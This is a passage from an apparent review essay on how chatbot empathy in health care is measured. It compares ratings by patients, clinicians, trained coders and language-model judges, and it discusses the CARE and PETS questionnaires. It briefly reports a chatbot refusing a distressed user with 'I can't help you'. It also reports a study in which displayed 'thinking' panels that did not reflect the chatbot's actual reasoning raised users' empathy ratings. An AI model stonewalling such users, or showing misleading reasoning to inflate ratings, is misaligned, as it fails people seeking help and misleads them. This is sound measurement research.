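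German patients gave similar ratings. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) took 100 questions from a website where specialists answer the public. The 64 patients rated GPT-4's empathy at 4.18 on average and the specialists' at 2.70, while the 15 physician raters gave averages of 4.49 and 3.07.

Sixteen of GPT-4's 100 replies were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician, and physicians rated those replies clearly less useful and less correct than the rest. Patients rated them as highly as the other replies for both empathy and usefulness. Patients' scores therefore can't serve as a safety check, even when they are a good measure of how a reply comes across.

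Messages from patients to their own cancer doctors produced the sharpest disagreement. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 17 Chinese oncologists supplied 4,257 records of written consultations. The researchers fed the patients' side of each to GPT-4. Three oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer then rated the empathy of both sets of replies on a five-point scale. The published counts give these averages:

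| What the patient wanted | Oncologists' rating of doctors | Oncologists' rating of GPT-4 | Patients' rating of doctors | Patients' rating of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of symptoms or results | 2.48 | 4.01 | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Help with a treatment decision | 3.13 | 3.43 | 3.94 | 2.56 |

For explanations, the oncologists rated GPT-4 much higher than the doctors, while the patients saw almost no difference. For treatment decisions, the oncologists still slightly favoured GPT-4, but the patients rated the doctors much higher.

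Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's long replies looked empathic to oncologists but left patients struggling to find the main point. Missing information probably mattered too, because patients often left their history out of their messages. Their doctors already knew them, but GPT-4 had only the messages. If a patient mentions nausea, a doctor who remembers her chemotherapy can respond to what she is going through, while a chatbot without that information may offer tips on diet.

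The patients' empathy scores may also reflect their general opinion of the replies. For treatment decisions, they also rated GPT-4 much lower on completeness and trustworthiness, as a halo effect would predict. The study had only 20 patients and three oncologists, however many replies the patients read, so its tiny p-values are weak evidence of whether another 20 patients would have agreed.

Three smaller or less clear results fill in the picture:

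- In *ChatGPT4's proficiency in addressing patients' questions on systemic lupus erythematosus* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), rheumatologists scored GPT-4 0.46 points higher than specialists on a scale from 0 to 10, but patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease, found the two comparable. The pattern changed with language. By Howcroft's figures, only the rheumatologists saw a significant advantage in Chinese (0.48) and only the patients saw one in English (1.32). The last figure is hard to square with Xu's own summary of the patients' views, so it deserves little weight.
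- Reynolds and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions*, had seven physicians and three other people rate replies to 31 messages from a clinic's records. Both groups leaned towards the dermatologists, though with only three non-physicians their result was not significant on its own.
- Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, used 263 questions and answers from a Chinese book on inflammatory bowel disease. Three patients reportedly found the book's answers more empathic than ChatGPT's, while three physicians saw no difference. The overall averages in the paper point the other way, so the direction is uncertain.

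Both studies in which patients clearly favoured the chatbot compared it with doctors answering strangers online. The chatbot impressed patients less when the doctors knew the person they were writing to or, if Yan's result holds, had polished their answers for a book. That could explain much of the conflict between the studies, but there are too few of them to separate the effect of the doctors' replies from the effects of country, disease and chatbot.

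Clinicians don't always rate chatbots as more empathetic than physicians. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, 30 health professionals rated written explanations. For empathy, 43.0% of the physicians' explanations and 42.1% of the AI's scored at least 4, which was no clear difference. The figure was 85.2% for AI drafts that physicians had revised.

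### Ratings from people in the conversation

Of Howcroft's 15 studies, the closest to a live consultation is a randomised trial by Wan and colleagues at a hospital reception in China. Software transcribed patients' spoken questions, GPT-3.5 wrote replies under nurses' supervision, and the patients heard the replies as speech. The trial covered 2,164 live queries, but laypeople and health professionals rated empathy by reading transcripts. This also puts the nurses at a disadvantage, because raters can't hear a nurse's kind tone but can still read a chatbot's kind words.

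Google came closer to user ratings when it tested AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot. Actors played patients in text conversations with AMIE and then rated those conversations. They could judge things that a reader of a single reply can't, such as whether the chatbot asked sensible questions and took account of the answers. But because the actors' worries were scripted, their scores can't show whether a chatbot would draw out a fear that a real user hesitates to mention.

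That ability is mostly missing from the studies of written replies. Bai's version of GPT-4 received the patients' messages in their original order but could not ask the patients anything, and Ayers and Chen used one question and one answer. A doctor who writes "What worries you most about the scan?" may be starting a very empathic conversation, but a rater who sees only that line could reasonably mark it down for not answering the question.

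Researchers could measure how much proxy ratings differ from users' ratings by asking people to fill in the CARE measure after a chat about their own health, then having clinicians and patients with the same illness rate the transcripts. If users' and proxies' scores correlated at 0.3, about 320 conversations would be enough to estimate that correlation to within 0.1.

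## User ratings set against coding of the same chatbot replies

Having users and trained coders score the same chatbot conversations would show directly what each method detects that the other misses. Few studies have come close to this design. Some compare coding with ratings from people standing in for the users, while others survey the users themselves but have a language model do the coding.

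### Thirteen coded features and 1,454 readers

The largest comparison, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, recruited 1,454 American adults online to stand in for patients. It used 65 of the 195 Reddit questions that Ayers and colleagues had collected, each with a doctor's reply and one from ChatGPT. Each adult read one question and one reply, imagined having asked the question, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told each reader, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply.

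| | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's text scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label. The physician label added about 0.3 points to either text.

Eleven trained research assistants, who didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the replies, scored them on 13 features. Five or six of them read each reply and marked each feature from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). They considered both how strongly and how often a feature came across, so the method falls between counting sentences and rating a whole reply. The table shows the six largest differences and two smaller ones for features closer to the usual idea of empathy.

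| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, shows active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Validates emotion or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
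| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

Several of the largest differences are in things a short reply has little room for, and the Reddit doctors wrote much shorter replies than ChatGPT.

The researchers combined coded features that tended to occur together into a few composite scores, then tested how well these scores predicted readers' empathy ratings within each set of 65 replies. Three composites explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies, while four composites explained only 22% for ChatGPT's replies. The usual approximation gives this gap of 40 percentage points a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

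The coding easily separates ChatGPT's replies from the physicians', but it predicts much less reliably which of ChatGPT's replies readers will find empathic. This seriously limits its use for choosing between two versions of a chatbot.

### Why the codes explain so little about chatbot replies

One possible reason is that ChatGPT writes everything in the same style. If every reply expressed sympathy and recommended seeing a doctor, those features couldn't explain why readers preferred some replies to others.

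The published standard deviations mostly contradict this. ChatGPT's replies varied more than the physicians' on seven of the 13 features, including validation (0.81 against 0.45) and reassurance (0.61 against 0.50). Readers' average ratings varied about as much for ChatGPT's replies (0.80) as for the physicians' (0.76), so there was enough variation in the ratings to explain. ChatGPT's replies were clearly more uniform in encouraging follow-up and in how hurried they seemed (0.31 against 0.60).

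That last feature suggests a better explanation. In the physicians' replies, not seeming hurried went together with validation, reassurance and listening, and they formed one composite. In ChatGPT's replies, it belonged to a separate composite. A volunteer doctor who takes the time to acknowledge someone's fear probably takes more care over the rest of the reply too, so the codes may partly measure effort, which readers reward. A chatbot can produce a sympathetic sentence without effort, so the sentence is a weaker sign of what the rest of the reply is like.

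Readers may also have responded to how well a reply fitted the question. The coders recorded whether a reply validated an emotion, but not whether that emotion was the one that mattered most. If sympathy is common in the replies, the choice of emotion may distinguish a good reply from an ordinary one. Psychotherapy research gives this some support, since the number of empathic reflections a therapist makes predicts almost nothing about how clients fare.

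Some of the unexplained variation must also be noise, because only about 11 people read each reply. But this applies to both sets, so noise can explain the gap only if readers disagreed more with one another about ChatGPT's replies.

Researchers could test these explanations by adding reply length and a rating of fit to the analysis. If the codes mostly track effort, they should lose much of their predictive power for physicians' replies once length is included. If fit is the missing factor, adding it should raise the 22% substantially.

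### Counting, rating and reply length

Coders who count empathic remarks can rank clinicians above a chatbot, even though most ratings favour chatbots. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI in health*, recruited 18 people with real skin concerns. A dermatologist wrote the replies in ten of the chats. In the other eight, Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, wrote them, and a dermatologist edited them where necessary. All the participants believed they were chatting with an AI, so the source label can't explain any difference between the two groups.

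Two researchers coded the messages and found that the dermatologists sent significantly more appreciative ones. Howcroft and colleagues report that the dermatologists also used more empathic language overall, although the model expressed compassion more often. The users reported how worried they were about their skin but did not rate empathy. On a scale from 0 to 4, their worry averaged 1.9 before the chat, 1.4 just afterwards and 0.9 two weeks later. The two groups did not differ significantly, but a study of 18 people could detect only a very large difference.

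The count depends heavily on the length of the conversation. Messages had about the same number of words in both groups, but the dermatologists sent significantly more of them. If a dermatologist expresses appreciation in four of 16 messages and the model does so in two of eight, the dermatologist's count is twice as high, although the proportion is the same.

The model's conversations may have been shorter because its developers had trained it to answer single questions. The supervising dermatologists complained that it diagnosed too quickly. Doing so could be a real failure of empathy, since it gives the user less chance to explain, but a count of empathic phrases would show the same drop if the model were just efficient.

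Even when conversations are equally long, counting can give a higher score to several routine thank-yous than to one remark that identifies what the user fears most. Someone rating the whole conversation might prefer the single remark.

In the Reddit comparison, ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long as the doctors'. The side that wrote more therefore scored higher in both studies, the chatbot in this one and the clinicians in the other. Soroudi and colleagues, in a study included in Howcroft's review, tested length more directly by having medical students rate full and brief ChatGPT replies against replies from plastic surgeons and other clinicians. The full replies scored significantly higher than the clinicians', while the brief ones did not (p = 0.125). This suggests that length accounts for part of ChatGPT's advantage, though it doesn't prove that the brief replies were no better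 than the clinicians'.

Reply length had no significant effect on users' empathy ratings in *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), although one chatbot's replies averaged 651 characters and another's 1,827. In the study, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations, each with one of four chatbots, mostly about work, writing or personal problems. After each conversation, they rated every reply they had received for empathy.

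Users may rely less on length than proxies do because they know whether a reply dealt with their problem. Alternatively, length may matter mainly when a reply is too short to address the person at all. These chatbots rarely wrote such replies, and 651 characters is roughly 110 words, about twice the average for the Reddit doctors.

Coders could correct for length by counting empathic remarks per 100 words. That would remove the advantage of longer replies, but it would also penalise a chatbot for explaining a scan result fully, which counts as part of empathy in the CARE measure.

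### What users noticed about their own conversations

Some of Suh's participants explained their ratings, and their comments show how a coder could misjudge a reply. One participant wrote about guilt and heartbreak over suing a sister. The chatbot replied that it was really sorry but couldn't provide the help needed, and recommended talking to a professional or someone trusted. The participant called the exchange "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'", but Shetty's coding rules count a similar expression of sorrow as empathy.

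Another participant told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming. It apologised and gave three more. The participant rated that reply "poor" and called its empathy superficial, although a coder might well have credited the apology.

Conversely, users can perceive empathy in a reply where a coder looking for emotional language would find none. When a chatbot warned that its examples were simplified and didn't cover every case, a participant took this as a sign that it was considering the request from several angles.

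When a user rated at least one reply "poor" or worse on any aspect of empathy, their score for the whole conversation was 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjustment for the chatbot and the user's characteristics. Averaging the coded scores across replies could hide one bad reply. However, users who were already dissatisfied may have marked down both the reply and the conversation, so the figure doesn't show how much the bad reply itself lowered the overall score.

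In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) gave the CARE measure to 106 people who had just talked to a chatbot about their smoking. Users gave the chatbot an average of 42 out of 50, and 11% gave it the maximum. The paper compares this with the Scottish nurses in Bikker's study, who averaged 46.

Ali and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, code the same conversations for consistency with motivational interviewing. It classed 98% of the chatbot's utterances as consistent, compared with 92% in a public collection of good human counselling sessions and 48% in a collection of poor ones. The chatbot therefore scored higher than human professionals in the coding, although it scored lower than them on the users' questionnaire.

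This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the two comparisons involve different people. The nurses' patients may have felt loyal to them, and the counselling sessions were demonstrations from public websites. Consistency with motivational interviewing also differs from empathy, because a counsellor can ask technically correct questions without showing much understanding.

The coding also had a severe ceiling effect, with an average of 98% and a standard deviation of only 3.6 percentage points. The CARE answers were more informative. Users gave the chatbot relatively low marks for taking an interest in them as a whole person and making a plan with them, which are both hard to judge one utterance at a time.

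GPT-4o also powered the chatbot, so it was coding its own output. Ali and colleagues checked the automated coding against coding by four people on ten conversations, and overall agreement on the chatbot's utterances was decent (kappa 0.68). They released the transcripts, the codes and the CARE answers, so other researchers can have people code all 106 conversations and correlate those codes with the users' scores.

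### A coaching chatbot whose users overlooked the empathy

Users can also overlook empathy that coders find. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, a different team from the one behind the dermatology study, built three versions of a WhatsApp coach for people who wanted to be more active. All three used GPT-4o:

- The Non-Empathetic version had instructions not to express empathy.
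- The Standard version had instructions to express empathy but no detailed guidance on how.
- The Empathetic version also had software that looked for cues such as self-criticism in the user's messages and suggested responses based on how health professionals had answered similar cues.

Participants switched versions every week for six weeks. The analysis covers 13 of the 33 people who started.

Their empathy ratings rose in the intended order, from 4.62 for the Non-Empathetic version to 4.79 and 4.96, but the margins of error were about 0.7 to 0.9 points either way. Some participants rated the Non-Empathetic version as the most empathic. In interviews, many said they hadn't noticed a difference, and one said that empathy didn't matter in a fitness coach.

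Over an average week, daily step counts fell by 96 with the Non-Empathetic version and rose by 82 with the Standard version and 99 with the Empathetic version. Li and colleagues argue that warmth can influence people who don't notice it, much as a pleasant tone of voice can make advice more persuasive. If they are right, a developer who looked only at users' empathy ratings could discard the version that helped users most. Li and colleagues also suggest that people without psychological training may judge empathy by rough impressions, or may not look for it in a fitness coach.

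To check whether the versions differed, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, code 237 conversations for how far the chatbot expressed warmth, communicated understanding and explored the user's experience. The Non-Empathetic version scored significantly lower on all three, but the Standard and Empathetic versions didn't differ significantly on any. Users may therefore have been unable to tell those two apart because there was little difference to notice. The case against relying on user ratings depends on users' failure to pick out the Non-Empathetic version.

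The coded warmth of a conversation correlated at 0.25 with how useful the user found the chatbot's advice and at 0.16 with the user's intention to follow it. Both correlations are small. Because the same people contributed many conversations, a few talkative, enthusiastic users could have produced these correlations by prompting warmer replies and also giving higher ratings.

The step counts are much too imprecise to support the argument. The changes are about 100 steps, with ± values between 824 and 1,346. If these are 95% margins of error, reliably detecting the difference between the Non-Empathetic and Empathetic versions would take well over a thousand people. The Standard version had the highest average step count (5,217 a day, compared with 4,885 for the Empathetic version). Participants also reported their own steps, so the outcome wasn't fully independent of them.

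Two outcomes, users' intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so, developed significantly more favourably over time with the Empathetic version than with the Non-Empathetic one (p = 0.031 and 0.047). But there were two such comparisons for each of four outcomes, and a standard correction for eight tests would require p-values below about 0.006.

The dropouts provide no stronger evidence. Of the 18 people who left early, nine last talked to the Non-Empathetic version, six to the Standard version and three to the Empathetic version. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

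Users who noticed no difference reported perceived empathy correctly, even if they missed expressed empathy that Gemini detected, so even a large study with the same results wouldn't show that they were wrong about empathy. The step counts would show only that users' empathy ratings are a poor predictor of which version gets people to walk.

### Language models as coders

The main practical objection to coding is the time it takes. Using a language model removes that objection, but researchers then have to decide whose judgement the model should reproduce.

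Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared how three communication experts, three language models and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) judged 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions from four frameworks for assessing empathic communication. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For some conversations, they also had ratings from the people who had sought support.

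| Who is compared | Median weighted kappa | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 | 21 |
| Experts with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 21 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.33 | 21 |
| Support-seekers with crowdworkers | 0.33 | 6 |
| Support-seekers with experts | 0.11 | 6 |

Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, which is good evidence that it can stand in for an expert on many of these questions, including those about giving practical advice and exploring the other person's experience. It did worse at recognising when a reply dismissed someone's emotions. On that question, the experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, but their agreement with Gemini was only 0.17. An automated coder with this weakness could miss the replies that hurt users most.

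The experts sometimes disagreed about central aspects of empathy. Their median agreement was only 0.29 on whether a reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences. However, they had little training in the frameworks, so a team that practised together would probably agree more.

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter said that everyone wishes things were different. The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating a personal difficulty as something everyone has, while one crowdworker thought it validated those feelings. The experts' knowledge of communication isn't enough to establish which reading is closer to how the recipient felt.

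The last row of the table matters most for chatbots. The experts barely agreed with the recipients of the support, so a language model that matched the experts' judgements perfectly would barely agree with the recipients either. Kumar and colleagues warn that support-seekers and crowdworkers may have agreed better with each other only because both gave generous scores out of politeness. This is plausible, because weighted kappa, unlike a correlation, falls when one group is consistently stricter. The experts may therefore have ranked the replies more like the recipients did than the kappa of 0.11 suggests. The supporters in this comparison were people, so the figure may not apply to chatbot replies.

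A model's agreement with experts is also a poor guide to its agreement with users, which researchers have to measure directly. If 0.60 and 0.11 were correlations, for example, the correlation between the model and the users could be anywhere from −0.73 to 0.86.

Suh and colleagues compared users' empathy ratings of 672 chatbot conversations with GPT-4o's ratings of the same conversations. They gave GPT-4o the full text, definitions of seven aspects of empathy and a rating guide. The rank correlation was 0.37, not far from the 0.29 between patients and trained raters in the English GP study. GPT-4o's rating matched the user's on a five-level scale in 48.7% of conversations. Always choosing the top level would have matched 46.7%, because users gave that rating to 314 of the 672 conversations.

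Newer models may do better, but transcripts leave out some of what users base their ratings on. Comments from Suh's participants revealed expectations they had never typed into the chat.

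## Whether the questionnaire keeps its meaning when the clinician is a chatbot

Smokers gave the stop-smoking chatbot an average of 42 out of 50 on the CARE measure, while the Scottish nurses' patients gave an average of 46. Comparing the two averages makes sense only if a score means the same thing for a chatbot as for a nurse. Researchers tend to assume it does. *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling*, for example, describes a plan to "directly compare" a chatbot's empathic skills with those of human counsellors by converting CARE answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

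Mercer's group developed the questionnaire for consultations with GPs. When Bikker and colleagues wanted to use it for consultations with nurses, they tested it again and called for further tests with physiotherapists, podiatrists and other professions. A chatbot differs from a GP much more than a podiatrist does, so the questionnaire needs testing with chatbots too.

### The ten CARE items with a chatbot

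| CARE item | What changes with a chatbot | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Putting you at ease | Only the wording can do it, not a face or voice | Yes |
| Letting you tell your story | A text chatbot can't interrupt, but it can answer too soon | Needs rewording |
| Really listening | The user can't see any listening, only whether the reply uses what they wrote | Needs rewording |
| Interest in you as a whole person | The chatbot can ask about the user's life, but the user may doubt that it is interested | Partly presumes a person |
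| Fully understanding your concerns | Little, because the user still knows the real worry | Yes |
| Showing care and compassion | The user may see caring words and doubt that anything cares | Presumes a person |
| Being positive | Little | Yes |
| Explaining things clearly | Little | Yes |
| Helping you take control | Little, if the conversation is about something the user can control | Yes |
| Making a plan with you | The chatbot can suggest a plan, but usually can't order a scan or follow up | Needs rewording |

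Every text chatbot would deserve full marks for not interrupting, so the item on telling one's story has to cover a different failure, which is giving advice too early. If the woman with the spot on her lung mentions her scan and immediately gets eight paragraphs about lung nodules, she may never mention her son. A better question would be whether the chatbot let her say everything she wanted to before it gave advice.

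The form's example of bad listening, looking at notes or a screen, doesn't apply to a chat. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 American chatbot users, who felt that a chatbot understood them when it went beyond repeating their words, remembered details they had mentioned or asked a perceptive follow-up question. An item on whether the replies took account of what the user had written would cover much of this.

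The item on interest in the whole person is harder to reword. If a GP asks a patient who is at home with her, she will probably take the question as kindness, but the same question from a chatbot could feel like data collection. Before the interviewer had mentioned privacy, some of Cao's participants brought up the danger of telling a chatbot too much. A user could therefore rate a chatbot lower for asking a question that she would have praised her doctor for asking.

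Users could take the item on care and compassion to be about the chatbot's words or about whether it actually cares, an ambiguity that hardly matters with doctors. After reading the same reply, one user might tick "excellent" because the words were caring, while another ticks "poor" because a machine can't care. Their scores would differ by four points, though both answered honestly. Other items may have the same problem. According to *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients*, the developers of the CARE measure regard the first six items as mainly about the affective side of empathy, which people are most likely to deny to a machine.

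Explaining things clearly doesn't require a person, so a chatbot could offset a lower score on compassion with a higher score on this item and get the same total as a nurse.

Whether the last two items apply may depend more on the conversation than on who conducts it. Nyman, Noromies and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, gave the form to 75 students at a Finnish university after short online interviews about their well-being. The students answered "not applicable" 128 times, 99 of them for taking control and making a plan, which is about two thirds of all answers to those two items. For the stop-smoking chatbot, a low mark for planning may even reflect good practice. The clinicians who worked with Ali and colleagues had the chatbot wait to plan until the smoker seemed ready, because planning too early can put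 people off.

"Does not apply" answers can also distort the total. Ali and colleagues describe the items as scored from 0 to 5, and *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections for Increasing Readiness to Quit*, which covers an earlier version of the chatbot, describes six options and a total from 0 to 50. The standard form has only five grades, from 1 to 5, so the sixth option is presumably "does not apply". If it counted as zero, a user who ticked it once and answered "excellent" to everything else would score 45 instead of 50. This scoring could then explain part of the gap between the chatbot and the nurses.

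Rewording the items would make the form fairer to chatbots, but nobody could then compare the results with existing scores for doctors and nurses. Researchers would have to collect new scores for human clinicians using the reworded items.

### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people who perceive the same amount of empathy give the same answers on average, whichever kind of clinician they are rating. Researchers test this with a simple model of each item:

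answer = intercept + loading × perceived empathy + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on perceived empathy, and the intercept is the level at which answers to that item start. The test has three stages:

- Configural invariance means that the same items belong together for doctors and for chatbots.
- Metric invariance means that each item also has the same loading for both.
- Scalar invariance means that each item has the same intercept as well. Comparing average scores requires this.

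Suppose people find a nurse and a chatbot equally empathic, but give any machine one point less for interest in the whole person and one point less for compassion. The loadings would be the same, but two intercepts would differ, and the chatbot would score two points lower despite seeming just as empathic. That gap is larger than ChatGPT's 1.38-point lead over the neurologists in Maida's study.

To test whether the CARE measure keeps its meaning, researchers could randomly assign several hundred people with real health questions to a text chat with either a clinician or a chatbot. They would then fit a factor model to the ratings three times, first letting all parameters differ between the two groups, then holding the loadings equal across groups, and finally holding the intercepts equal too. If the fit gets clearly worse when either constraint is added, the items don't work the same way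 for clinicians and chatbots.

No study appears to have done this with AI for either the CARE measure or the Jefferson patient scale. All of Ali's participants rated a chatbot, so there was no clinician to compare it with. Nyman and colleagues came closer, although their automated interviewer was a set of video clips rather than AI. Some students talked to live interviewers by video. Others unknowingly talked to recordings of the same interviewers, with a researcher choosing clips in response to their answers. The recordings received lower CARE scores, even compared with live interviews limited to the same six replies, so the students evidently felt that something other than the words was lacking. But with 25 students in each group, the study was too small to show whether the items had kept their meaning.

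Even a large test detects a prejudice against machines only if it affects some items more than others. If people gave machines one point less on every item, this would count as lower perceived empathy in the model, because all the answers would have moved together. Answers to the CARE items usually rise and fall together very closely, so a prejudice against machines might well affect all ten.

### A questionnaire designed for machines

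An alternative is to start again with machines in mind. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, argue that questionnaires about human empathy may not be valid for systems that can't feel emotions, or that users don't believe can feel them. They interviewed 18 experts, mostly in human-computer interaction and psychology, and drew up 100 statements. Further experts cut these to 38. Then 324 people used them to rate imagined encounters with robots, apps and chatbots, and statistical analysis reduced the list to ten items in two groups:

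- Emotional responsiveness covers whether the system considered the user's mental state, seemed emotionally intelligent, expressed emotions, sympathised, showed interest and helped the user cope with an emotional situation.
- Understanding and trust covers whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and whether the user trusted it.

| | CARE measure | PETS |
|---|---|---|
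| Who shaped the items | Patients, alongside existing questionnaires | Experts in technology and psychology |
| What the person rates | How good the clinician was at each thing | Agreement with statements about the system |
| Answers | Five grades, or "does not apply" | Slider from 0 to 100 |
| Found only here | Telling one's story, explaining, planning | Trust, expressing emotions |

"The system cared about me" and "The system shared my feelings" were among the 38 statements but were eliminated by the statistical analysis, not because anyone decided that caring was irrelevant to machines. The experts did reject "The system was easy to understand" as not relevant enough to empathy, although clear explanation is worth up to five points on the CARE form.

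PETS is better than the CARE measure for comparing chatbots, because none of its items require a consultation. But it can't show whether a chatbot is more empathic than a doctor, since its statements are about "the system" and were validated only on technology. I also doubt that "The system expressed emotions" belongs in a medical questionnaire. A chatbot could score higher on it by claiming to feel sad about a scan result than by calmly addressing the patient's fear.

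In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) used PETS with people who had talked to the chatbot themselves. The 234 participants described a habit they wanted to change and, separately, a situation that had upset them, and GPT-4o wrote one suggestion for each. Before each suggestion, some participants saw a panel for five seconds with the chatbot's supposed thinking, which was about giving either emotional support or expert advice. The others saw no panel. GPT-4o followed the same instructions for writing the suggestions in all groups.

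| Panel | Emotional responsiveness | Understanding and trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 49.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| Expertise | 39.2 | 71.6 | 52.2 |
| None | 35.2 | 61.7 | 45.8 |

The emotional panel raised emotional responsiveness scores by about 14 points compared with no panel, while the expertise panel significantly raised only the scores for understanding and trust. A single total score would have hidden this difference. GPT-4o wrote the panel text in response to a separate instruction to describe the chatbot's values, so the text didn't show how the chatbot had arrived at its suggestion. A developer could therefore raise users' empathy ratings without improving the advice.

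Part of the increase may come from the five-second wait, which only people who saw a panel had. One participant liked that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". The wait can't explain the 10-point gap between the two panels, but that gap was only just significant (p = 0.047).

A coder who read only the suggestions would presumably have found little difference between the groups. That result would fairly reflect the quality of the suggestions, but it would miss part of the conversation because users also saw the panel. Coders should therefore see everything that appeared on the user's screen.

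PETS scores also depend on the topic. Emotional responsiveness averaged 45.4 for upsetting situations and 36.9 for habits. A chatbot used mostly for questions about diet could score lower than one used mostly to talk about grief, even if both respond equally well.

Researchers have tested PETS for measurement invariance between languages rather than between machines and people. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, compared 200 people who used the English version with 200 who used a Chinese one. Each person rated one of four videos of somebody using a system. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, fell from 0.974 to 0.971 with loadings held equal across languages and to 0.964 with intercepts held equal. A common rule of thumb tolerates a drop of 0.01 at each step, so the scale passed.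 However, equal intercepts clearly fail the stricter test of whether the fit worsened by more than chance would explain (chi-square 32.8 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001).

The two groups gave similar ratings to the systems designed to be empathic, but Chinese participants rated the plain apps much higher, with medians up to 52 points higher for emotional responsiveness. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that Chinese respondents may avoid the lowest end of a scale, that the two recruitment companies may have supplied different kinds of people, or that cultures may interpret an absence of empathy differently. So a questionnaire can pass the usual test and still produce a large gap between groups that may have little to do with the systems.

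### What people think is behind the words

Telling people that a human wrote a reply makes it seem more empathic. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one, people described a recent emotional experience and received a reply they believed was written by either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every reply. People who thought a human wrote it rated its empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher, so a randomly chosen rating from that group had about a 60% chance of being higher than one from the group who thought an AI wrote it. In the Reddit comparison, the physician label similarly added about 0.3 points out of 5, but those readers were rating replies to somebody else.

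Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 participants. Replies labelled as human averaged 9.15 out of 10 and those labelled as AI 8.46, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The label significantly affected ratings of how much the writer shared the person's feelings and cared, but not ratings of understanding (p = 0.078). Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care.

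*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human text, but rate any text lower if they think an AI wrote it. Nobody knows how large that drop is in medicine. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* that Rubin's studies concerned emotional support rather than clinical encounters. A patient who mainly wants to understand her scan may care less about who is writing.

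The label effect is arguably a bias to remove. The words are identical, so a difference in scores can't reflect their quality. Drug trials hide which pill is which for the same reason. Attitudes to AI may also change, which would raise or lower a chatbot's score even if its replies stayed the same.

The opposite view, that patients should know they are rating a chatbot, follows from the argument for asking patients at all. If empathy in care exists for the patient's sake, her experience matters, and that experience includes knowing that someone chose to spend time on her. A birthday card from a friend means more than an identical one sent automatically by a shop's computer, and it isn't a mistake to prefer the friend's card. On this view, a user who knows she is talking to a chatbot and feels less cared for has reported something true, and a questionnaire given with the label hidden would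 measure empathy in a situation she will never be in.

I think both answers are right, but for different purposes. Researchers who want to know how good the text is should hide the label. If they want to know what a service is like for its users, they should tell people truthfully whether a person or a chatbot is writing. If user ratings are to be the standard, the second kind of test is the one that matters, because a chatbot's users normally know what it is.

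The chatbot label may lower the scores of one style of reply more than another, so it can affect a comparison between two chatbots even though both have the same label. Suppose version A writes as if it shared the user's feelings, and version B concentrates on understanding the problem. With the label hidden, A might score 8.6 and B 8.3. If showing the label lowered A's score by a full point and B's by only 0.2, B would win by 8.1 to 7.6, and a developer who had relied on the blind test would have chosen the wrong version.

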